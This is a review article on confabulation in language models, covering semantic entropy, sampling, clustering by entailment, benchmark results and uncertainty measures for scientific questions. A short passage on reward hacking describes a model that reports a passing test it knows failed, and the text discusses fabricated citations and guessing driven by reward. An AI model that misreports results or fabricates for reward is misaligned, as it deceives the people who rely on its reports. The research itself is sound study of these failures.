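# Detecting and reducing confabulation in language models: uncertainty estimation and retrieval in scientific question answering

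## Which errors count as confabulation, and why models make them

Confabulation is an error in which a large language model gives a fluent answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed (the number used to start a computer's random number generator). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give an example from cancer medicine. When asked "What is the target of sotorasib?", a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D, even though the instructions are the same. These are different mutations of one protein, and the drug binds the G12C form. Even the model's correct answers deserve little trust, since a different seed could have produced a wrong one.

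Researchers have taken two main approaches to confabulation. One is to measure the model's uncertainty, usually by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. A well-known example is semantic entropy, which scores how far the answers differ in meaning. The other is retrieval, which gives the model passages from the scientific literature to answer from. Neither addresses every kind of error, so it matters which kind a system is making.

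### Errors that look the same on the page

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from several other failures that produce equally fluent falsehoods. One is consistent error caused by bad training data. A model trained on many pages claiming that people use a tenth of their brains may repeat the claim in ten answers out of ten, so asking again does not reveal the error. Failures of reasoning can be just as consistent. A model that converts micrograms to milligrams the wrong way round will get every dose wrong by the same factor.

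Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, reserves the stronger charge of deception for cases where a model represents a difference between what it believes and what it reports, and acts on that difference. This would include a model that registers a failed test but reports a pass because a pass earns reward, but not a model that outputs G12D by chance.

An output is unfaithful when it misrepresents a source the model was given. If an abstract reports no benefit from a treatment and the model's summary reports longer survival, the summary is unfaithful even if later trials show longer survival. In older taxonomies, an error is intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world.

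Some errors fit more than one category. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The right answer is 1, but over ten trials the model answered 2 or 3. The error is a failure of representation if classified by cause, because the model processes chunks of text rather than letters. The cause is systematic, but the answers vary, so the error is a confabulation if classified by behaviour. A system's builder can observe only the behaviour, and a check that relies on repetition would flag the error.

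Researchers disagree about what to call these errors. Critics of "hallucination" object that it makes a program sound like a person. Kalai and colleagues keep the word but concede that the error differs fundamentally from human perception. Farquhar and colleagues also keep it as a label for a broad family of errors, but think it unhelpful to lump distinct mechanisms together under it. "Confabulation" also likens a program to a person, since neurologists use it for false memories that a patient offers without meaning to deceive. Researchers also disagree about which errors it covers. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which presents a test of expert-level questions, uses "confabulation/hallucination" as a single term. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines confabulation by its cause, as answering without enough knowledge. Here, hallucination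 means any fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source, and confabulation means only the wrong answers that change with irrelevant details.

### Tokens, sampling and scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one model splits DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12", it might give "C" a probability of two-thirds and "D" one-third. Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so about a third of the answers would name the wrong mutation, G12D.

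Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Odds of 2 to 1 for "C" become 4 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5, and as the temperature nears zero the model picks "C" almost every time. A low temperature hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. If the odds had favoured "D", a temperature of zero would have produced the same wrong answer on every run, and a user who asked twice might have taken the repeated answer as a sign that the model knew it.

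A base model is trained only to predict text. Given the sotorasib question, it may continue with four multiple-choice options, as an exam paper would. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests, and answers the question. Developers call all training after the initial prediction stage (pretraining) post-training. It often includes reinforcement learning, which trains the model using rewards for its outputs. A model answers closed-book when it has no documents or search tool, as when it is given the sotorasib question without the drug label.

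An uncertainty score should both rank answers well and be well calibrated. It ranks answers well if wrong ones get higher uncertainty than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer scores as more uncertain than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.8 means this holds for 80 pairs in 100, and 0.5 is chance. A score is well calibrated if stated confidence matches accuracy, so that 70 of 100 answers given at 70% confidence are right. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every confidence in a calibrated score ruins its calibration without changing the ranking. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence can't help decide which answers to withhold.

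### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. They explain such errors partly by pretraining and partly by the tests used to evaluate models.

The part about pretraining starts from an ideal case in which the training text contains no errors at all. Imagine a sorting test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. The theorem then ties the model's rate of false output to its rate of mistakes in sorting:

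error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is small compared with |E| for questions with many possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The proof considers two kinds of sorting mistake. The first is a falsehood that lands above the threshold, which the model produces with at least twice the probability it has in the sorting test. The second is a true statement that lands below the threshold. Such statements make up some share of real text, and a calibrated model gives about the same total share to everything it rates below the threshold. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that share, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

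No pattern links a person's name to their birthday, for example, so nobody can tell a true date from a false one if the training text never mentions that person's birthday. The number of such people can be estimated with a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the fraction of items seen exactly once to approximate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts occur once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

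The same reasoning may explain why these errors tend to be arbitrary. A model that put all its probability on one wrong date for each unknown person would be badly calibrated, because its confident statements would almost never match real text. A calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, so its answer varies from sample to sample. This applies to base models, but the spread may not remain after post-training, since reinforcement learning made GPT-4 noticeably less calibrated.

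The theorem sets a minimum error rate, but models have been notorious for inventing references at rates well above it. Publications get many mentions, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few should count as one-off facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, attributes these errors to poor storage, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This explanation is plausible, but it does not follow from the one-off argument. The 2024 theory by Kalai and Vempala, on which this work builds, has a different limit. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, it defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever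 it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The later theorem allows any set of errors but still assumes that the training text contains none; Kalai, Nachum and colleagues expect higher error rates when it does.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know", but developers choose between models partly by their test scores, and the usual tests discourage that answer. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave a little.

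Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring conceals. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues obtained these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy o4-mini wins, with nearly four times as many wrong answers.

Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence required. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. Stating the rule does not by itself produce good judgement. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude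 Opus 4.5) all scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the view that incentives explain confabulation. They argue that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, tracks associations between tokens, not facts about the world. In their account, a transformer must always produce a continuation, so it generates plausible fiction where its training data are sparse, and no reward can enable it to detect what is missing. Their evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when the check fails. They report that it blocked every false answer.

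An outside checker can help where a suitable store of facts exists, but its success does not show that a model cannot learn to abstain, and the GPT-5-mini results suggest otherwise. When instructed to make its best guess, the model answered nearly every question, and about 22% of its answers were right. Without that instruction, it answered 37% of the questions and got about 43% of those right. Abstaining at random would have left its accuracy at about 22%, so something inside the model separates better guesses from worse ones, though crudely. The reply also overlooks how much the two sides share. Kalai and colleagues derive errors from pretraining without assuming anything about transformers. The two sides disagree over whether those errors must persist. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, says they need not, because a model can abstain.

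It is harder to establish whether rewards cause the guessing. Naboulsi preregistered predictions and tested them on 900 questions from law, science and medicine, using open models at successive stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training, and asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in base models. These results fit the incentive account. However, if that account were right, the rise should have been concentrated on questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. A simple habit of following instructions could explain the other results. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

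### How often current models do it

The newest broad figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026. Models answer each of 3,000 questions once, closed-book, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's account of its methods. In the original design, described in *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used a prompt telling the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

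The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often users will see a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 22% of its responses were wrong. It failed to give a correct answer to 32% of the questions, so its hallucination rate, the share of those failures that were wrong answers, is about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that roughly 59% of its responses were right and 5% were wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore answers more questions correctly but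 also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. For a system that can pass hard questions to a person, Carbon is the safer choice.

Models have improved a great deal since November 2025, when the best net score was 4.8 and GPT-5 combined 39% accuracy with a hallucination rate of 81%. The old and new figures are not strictly comparable, but easier questions do not explain the gain, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. The questions are hard by design, so the rates will not apply to routine use. For science and health, the company charts each model's net score relative to the others in that domain instead of a hallucination rate. The best model can depend on the domain. In the 2025 edition, Claude 4.1 Opus led overall, but Grok 4 led both in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

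Asking a model each question only once does not show whether a wrong answer is a confabulation or a consistent error. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam comes closer to showing this because it measures how often models answer easy questions correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

An experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many errors are arbitrary. They drew two answers to each SimpleQA question, had the same model judge whether the two agreed, and counted a disagreement as an abstention. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, the kind of loss that makes developers reluctant to adopt such a check. Its wrong answers, calculated from the published scores, fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. The check also removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's and Grok 4's errors. Claude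 Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell only from about 30% to 20%, which means that most of its errors passed the check. The questions were trivia and the models predate the current generation, so the proportion of arbitrary errors may differ in science.

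## Computing semantic entropy from repeated answers

With ten answers to the same question instead of two, a program can measure how widely the answers are spread as well as whether they agree. The usual measure is entropy, a quantity from information theory that is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as more outcomes become likely. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, applied it to the meanings of a model's answers instead of their wording, and called the result semantic entropy. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues changed the calculation and tested it on more kinds of questions, including biomedical ones.

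### Why entropy over wordings misleads

Multiplying together the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, written P(s | x) for an answer s to a question x. Predictive entropy is the entropy of this distribution:

PE(x) = −Σ P(s | x) ln P(s | x)

The sum runs over every possible answer, and there are far too many to list, so programs estimate it from a sample. Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is 0 for a model that always produces the same string and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for one that produces ten strings with equal probability.

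Those ten strings might be ten different claims or ten wordings of one claim. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "The target of sotorasib is the G12C mutant of KRAS" count as different outcomes because the strings differ. A model that gives the right answer in ten equally likely wordings therefore scores 2.30 nats, the same as a model that names ten different proteins. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two models asked for the capital of France. One names random cities and the other paraphrases "It is Paris", yet their predictive entropies can be similar.

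Merging answers that share a meaning removes this problem. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats. Combining the first two answers lowers it to 0.33.

Length causes a second distortion. Each extra token multiplies the probability of an answer by a number below one, so long answers look improbable. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 4-token answer has a probability of 0.41 and a 12-token answer 0.07, although the model was equally confident at every step. Length normalisation replaces the sum of the log-probabilities with their mean over the N tokens:

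(1/N) Σ ln P(token i | earlier tokens, x)

Both answers then get a value of 0.8. This assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length, which Farquhar and colleagues concede has little theoretical support, though it worked in their early experiments. In the 2023 tests it mattered a lot on CoQA, whose questions about supplied passages have answers of varying length, but made no difference on TriviaQA, where the answers are a few words long.

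### Drawing the answers

Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers from one model, changing only the random seed. They prompt the model to answer in a single brief but complete sentence. They sample at a temperature of 1. At each step they keep only the 50 most probable tokens (top-K sampling), and among those only the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 0.9 (nucleus sampling).

They also draw an answer at a temperature of 0.1 to represent what a user would receive, and mark that answer right or wrong. They compute the entropy from the other ten answers, so it describes the question more than any particular answer to it.

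The temperature should be high enough to reveal uncertainty but low enough to avoid nonsense. Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of base models, and got the best results at 0.5. At 1.5, many answers to CoQA questions were meaningless strings of words from the passage, and the accuracy of the program that grouped answers by meaning fell from over 92% to 61%. They also tried a form of beam search, which favours the most probable sequences, but it roughly halved the diversity of the answers and lowered the AUROC from 0.758 to 0.735. The later work, on instruction-tuned models, found the method fairly insensitive to such settings. A temperature that suits one model may still be wrong for another, so it is worth reading some of the sampled answers before trusting the scores.

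### Grouping answers by meaning

Two answers belong to the same semantic cluster if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough. For example, "Sotorasib inhibits KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib inhibits a form of KRAS", but the second sentence does not entail the first because it does not specify the mutation. The comparison must also include the question. "KRAS G12C" entails nothing on its own because it is not a sentence, but as a reply to "What is the target of sotorasib?" it means the same as "Sotorasib inhibits KRAS G12C".

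The clustering procedure is short:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of each existing cluster, in both directions, with the question attached.
3. If each of the two entails the other, add the new answer to that cluster.
4. If it matches no cluster, start a new one, then return to step 2 until no answers remain.

Comparing each answer with only one member of a cluster assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Automatic entailment judgments are sometimes wrong, so this does not always hold, and the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but noticed no harm from it.

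The judge can be a small model trained only for this task, natural language inference (NLI). This is usually a version of DeBERTa, which labels each pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The alternative is to ask a general language model for the same three labels. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for their sentence-length answers because its labels agreed well with human raters' labels and worked well for detecting errors.

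The small model, DeBERTa, may do just as well. Kuhn and colleagues tested it against 300 TriviaQA examples they had labelled by hand and found it 92.7% accurate. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared a newer DeBERTa with GPT-4o-mini. They drew 100 answers to each of 131 questions that have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent", and a person sorted the answers by meaning. For questions whose sampled answers had more than one meaning, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the person's on 84% of pairs and DeBERTa's on 85%. When all the answers to a question meant the same thing, GPT-4o-mini matched on 80% and DeBERTa on 89%.

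Those answers were short and about general knowledge. In science, the names of two mutations can differ by a single letter, and one term can be broader than another without this being obvious. Farquhar and colleagues found a case in which their system put "brain" and "central nervous system" in the same cluster, although the question asked what encephalitis inflames. They advise anyone building a real system to check examples from the field where it will be used.

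### From clusters to a score

The standard estimator adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster and divides by the total for all the sampled answers:

P(Cᵢ | x) = (sum of P(s | x) over answers in cluster i) / (sum of P(s | x) over all sampled answers)

It then takes the entropy over clusters:

SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ | x) ln P(Cᵢ | x)

Here P(s | x) is the length-normalised value. The division is needed because these values can add up to more than 1. Three answers at 0.8 each, for example, would total 2.4. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, keeps the two-way entailment rule and the entropy formula and changes only the judge.

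Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities. The discrete estimator avoids the need for them by using counts. If nᵢ of the M sampled answers fall in cluster i, then

P(Cᵢ | x) ≈ nᵢ / M

and the entropy formula stays the same.

Suppose that six of ten answers name KRAS G12C, three name G12D and one names a different protein. The cluster probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the discrete estimate is

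−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

If all ten answers named G12C in different words, the semantic entropy would be 0. The entropy over exact strings would be 2.30 in both cases if no two answers used the same wording.

| How ten answers divide | Share in the largest cluster | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 80% | 0.64 |
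| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 10% | 2.30 |

Entropy measures the spread of the whole set of answers, not the chance that the most common answer is right. An even split between two meanings scores lower than the 6, 3, 1 division, although its leading answer has less support. The score also does not depend on which cluster is right, so it would still be 0.90 if G12D had received six answers and G12C three.

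The discrete score is also coarse. Ten answers can form only 42 different combinations of cluster sizes, so the score can take at most 42 values, and many questions will tie.

Both estimators ignore how similar two clusters are. Nikitin and colleagues point out that semantic entropy treats "apple" as equally distinct from "granny smith" and "house". Their alternative measure accounts for partial similarity.

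The 2023 version used a different formula, the average of −ln P(Cᵢ | x) over the clusters, so a cluster with one answer counted as much as a cluster with six. For the shares in the example, it gives 1.34 instead of 0.90. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the two formulas should have the same expected value, but the newer one gave much better results in practice. They also fixed programming errors that had made the 2023 results much worse.

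McCabe and colleagues compared the cluster probabilities from the two estimators and found them almost identical on average. Token probabilities helped mainly when a very rare meaning turned up too often in the sample, so counting is enough for most systems.

### What ten answers miss

If a model gives answers with a particular meaning 10% of the time, the chance that none of ten sampled answers has that meaning is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a meaning with probability 0.05, the chance is 60%. Sampling 29 answers gives a 95% chance of seeing a meaning with probability 0.1 at least once.

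A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one otherwise, 35% of runs of ten answers will contain only the wrong answer and have an entropy of zero.

Missed meanings also make the estimate too low on average. McCabe and colleagues measured the shortfall on five open models by comparing the discrete estimate from ten answers with the standard estimate from 100. The error was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The mean squared error ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across the models, compared with 0.09 to 0.68 on HotpotQA, a general-knowledge set. BioASQ questions can have up to 15 reference answers, so a small sample can miss more meanings.

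The same idea of Turing's that gives an estimate of unseen birthdays can correct for unseen meanings. If f₁ clusters contain exactly one answer, the estimated share of probability that the sample covers is

Ĉ = 1 − f₁/M

In the 6, 3, 1 example, one cluster has a single answer, so Ĉ = 0.9. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the diversity of species from a small catch, and one of their formulas, the Chao–Shen estimator, uses this coverage to adjust the entropy. With pᵢ = nᵢ/M, it is

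−Σ Ĉpᵢ ln(Ĉpᵢ) / [1 − (1 − Ĉpᵢ)ᴹ]

Multiplying by Ĉ sets some probability aside for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that ten answers would include cluster i, so dividing by it gives extra weight to rare clusters to account for similar ones that the sample missed. The example's score rises from 0.90 to 1.06. On BioASQ, this correction reduced the mean squared error to between 0.96 and 1.31. A version by McCabe and colleagues that also uses the strength of entailment between answers reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) proposes a similar correction and finds that the gains are concentrated at the smallest sample sizes.

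The Chao–Shen correction has no effect when all ten answers agree. There are then no clusters with only one answer, so the estimated coverage is 100% and the score stays at zero. The correction also fails when all ten answers differ, because the estimated coverage is then zero.

Underestimation matters less if the aim is only to rank questions. Kuhn and colleagues tested up to 20 answers per question on CoQA and found no significant improvement beyond ten, and Farquhar and colleagues consider about five plenty. These findings are compatible with the large errors on BioASQ, since scores can be too low for almost every question and still put the questions in roughly the right order. The score itself still depends on the number of answers. It can reach at most 1.61 nats with five answers and 2.30 with ten, so a cut-off chosen for one number of answers will not carry over to another.

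### The cost in extra calls

Sampling requires generating ten answers in addition to the one shown to the user. The program compares nine pairs if all ten agree and 45 if they all differ. Checking each pair in both directions takes 18 to 90 calls to the judge, though the program can skip the second check when the first one fails. If the answers in the 6, 3, 1 example arrived in cluster order, they would need 12 comparisons, or at most 24 calls.

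These calls take little compute when the judge is a small dedicated model. Kuhn and colleagues estimated that DeBERTa compares a pair of answers faster than their main model could generate a single token. If the judge is a general language model, the dozens of calls for every uncertain question can take up a large part of the total compute.

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the method takes about ten times as much computation overall as a plain answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimate a five- to tenfold increase and try to avoid it by predicting semantic entropy from the model's internal activity. The increase scales with the computation needed for one answer, so repeated sampling adds the most for models that reason at length before they reply.

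### The founding test

The first evidence came from Kuhn and colleagues, who tested OPT on TriviaQA. Ten answers to the same question contained an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Semantic entropy predicted whether the model was right with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for counting the distinct meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test on five sets of questions:

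- BioASQ, from an annual challenge in biomedical question answering
- TriviaQA, a trivia set
- SQuAD, questions about passages from Wikipedia
- NQ-Open, real queries to Google Search
- SVAMP, elementary arithmetic problems in words

The researchers took 400 test questions from each set and asked them closed-book, because the models made too few errors to study when given the source passages. The six open, instruction-tuned models were LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. That made 30 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4 marked each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, and the researchers checked its marking against human judgements.

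They compared semantic entropy with three other measures. Naive entropy is the length-normalised entropy over wordings. For P(True), the model is shown its sampled answers and its main answer, then asked whether the main answer is true. The prompt includes up to 20 worked examples, and the probability the model gives to "true" is the confidence score. Embedding regression is a supervised classifier trained on labelled questions to predict errors from the model's internal state.

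The published averages pool all five sets. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison for BioASQ alone, on older models with about 7 billion parameters. The second column below is for one of those models.

| Measure | Mean AUROC over 30 combinations (Farquhar and colleagues) | AUROC on BioASQ, one model (Raveendran and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
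| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | 0.842 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | similar | 0.840 |
| P(True) | 0.698 | 0.790 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 | 0.678 |
| Supervised classifier | 0.687 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy's averages across the three model families and different model sizes all lay between 0.78 and 0.81, so the result did not depend on one unusual model. The supervised classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set, which is a serious weakness in a system that must handle new topics. On BioASQ, grouping answers by meaning still did much better than comparing their wording, but P(True) came much closer to semantic entropy. The BioASQ result comes from one model, which is too little evidence to tell whether it holds for biomedical questions in general.

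The test counted every wrong answer as an error to detect, including consistent errors that resampling would not reveal. The scores therefore understate how well semantic entropy detects confabulation itself. A supervised classifier can in principle learn to spot any kind of error, yet it did worse than semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that confabulations were a principal kind of error in these models. The inference is weak, because a classifier trained on a few hundred questions may have been a poor one.

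One BioASQ question is about the function of the STARD10 protein, and the reference answer is that it transfers lipids. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 Chat answered that it inhibits the mTOR pathway, which controls cell growth. In other samples, the same model answered that the protein regulates the cell's actin skeleton, that it suppresses recombination during meiosis, and that it promotes the breakdown of lipids in the liver. Each answer is fluent and specific, and a reader who saw only one would have little reason to doubt it, but the semantic entropy is high because the answers differ in meaning.

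Naive entropy was also high for this question, because the answers differed in wording as much as in meaning. Grouping by meaning helped on a question about which construction sector includes refineries and power plants. The model answered "industrial" in several different sentences. Naive entropy wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not.

The models in this test are long superseded, and later results are less favourable. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) tested semantic entropy on LLaMA 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The AUROCs on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open were between 0.66 and 0.78, but they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures because Li, Dai and Li marked the answers differently. For about 12% of the LLaMA model's wrong answers on SQuAD,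 all ten samples were identical, so semantic entropy missed these errors.

Semantic entropy also has stronger competitors now. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven measures by how well they detected wrong answers from five open models with at most 12 billion parameters. The standard and discrete estimators of semantic entropy both ranked between seventh and eleventh.

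## Choosing an uncertainty measure for scientific questions

Researchers have proposed dozens of uncertainty measures besides semantic entropy, and some of them do better in recent comparisons. Some measures need only the text of the answers, while others need token probabilities or the model's internal state, which only open models expose. A system that sends its most doubtful answers to a person needs only a measure that ranks answers well, but a system that shows users "90% sure" also needs the measure to be calibrated.

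### The options

| Measure | Computation | Access needed | Cost beyond the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | average log-probability of the answer's tokens | token probabilities | none |
| Stated confidence | the model gives a percentage when asked | text | one short call |
| P(True) | probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | token probabilities | one short call |
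| Claim-conditioned probability | product, over all tokens, of the probability share that keeps the meaning | likeliest alternatives to each token | many small entailment checks |
| Answer consistency | share of sampled answers with the same final answer | text | about ten more answers |
| Discrete semantic entropy | entropy over clusters of meaning | text | about ten more answers and up to 90 entailment checks |
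| Graded versions of semantic entropy | spread of the similarities between answers | text | about ten more answers and a comparison of all 45 pairs |
| Semantic entropy probe | a trained classifier predicts semantic entropy from the internal state | internal state | almost none after training |

Perplexity, the inverse of an answer's length-normalised probability, is the simplest use of token probabilities. It mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording.

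Claim-conditioned probability tries to separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the claim itself. At each token, an entailment model sorts the likeliest alternatives into those that keep the meaning and those that contradict it. The token's confidence is the share of their combined probability held by the alternatives that keep the meaning. In "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C", swapping "targets" for "inhibits" changes nothing important, so dividing probability between the two verbs does not lower the confidence. If C is twice as likely as D at the last letter, the confidence there falls to 0.67.

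Answer consistency gives each answer its own score. In the earlier example, with six answers for G12C, three for G12D and one for another protein, G12C scores 0.6 and G12D scores 0.3, whereas semantic entropy gives a single value of 0.90 nats for the whole question. Answer consistency ranges from 0 to 1, so it can serve as a confidence without conversion.

Graded versions replace the yes-or-no decision about shared meaning with a degree of similarity. Two common ones, Deg and EigV, treat the sampled answers as a network with stronger links between more similar answers. EigV is roughly the number of clusters, but it can be fractional. Deg is one minus the average similarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. In the example above, all-or-nothing similarity gives a Deg of 0.54. If the judge gives G12C and G12D a similarity of 0.5, Deg falls to 0.36. That drop would be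 reasonable for answers that overlap, such as "brain" and "central nervous system", but the two mutations are rival answers, so the lower score understates the disagreement.

The source of the similarity scores therefore matters in science. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts on the same topic get similar numbers even when they contradict each other. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* tests a graded measure that multiplies embedding similarity by two-way entailment. Weighting the two equally gave the highest AUROC. Relying almost wholly on entailment lowered it, and relying almost wholly on embeddings lowered it more. On all four question sets, including BioASQ, letting an answer belong partly to several clusters also worked better than assigning it to just one.

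Once trained, a semantic entropy probe avoids repeated sampling. To train it, the developer samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and fits a simple classifier to predict that entropy from the model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes while processing text. Training does not require knowing the correct answers.

### A test on long scientific answers

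*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison on scientific questions. It uses 685,000 responses from twelve open models, all instruction-tuned or trained to reason at length before answering, to questions from seven datasets. SciQ and ARC contain science questions that mostly test recall or short reasoning, GPQA has graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and SciBench has university problems that require formulas and units. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and GSM8K and SVAMP contain elementary mathematics problems.

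The researchers took 250 questions from each set, treating the easy and hard parts of ARC as separate sets, and sampled ten responses to each prompt. They split each multiple-choice question into four prompts, one per option, and asked the model to reason about whether that option was correct. The responses averaged 286 tokens on SVAMP and 2,403 on GPQA. They applied every measure to the same stored responses, so no measure could gain an advantage from a lucky sample.

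The study compared stated confidence, P(True), claim-conditioned probability and answer consistency. It left out semantic entropy, partly because the researchers regarded it as a method for single claims and partly because extracting claims from long answers produced tens to hundreds of trivial ones. This was a choice about how to apply semantic entropy, since the final answers had already been extracted and the clusters used to calculate answer consistency would also have given semantic entropy with no extra work. The study therefore does not show that answer consistency is better than semantic entropy.

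### Why token probabilities go to extremes

In a separate test on up to 20 open models, including base models, Müller and colleagues asked for a single letter, A to D, and used the probability the model gave that letter as its confidence. Many instruction-tuned models, though notably not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question. Calibration was also worse on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU, which has more questions that test recall.

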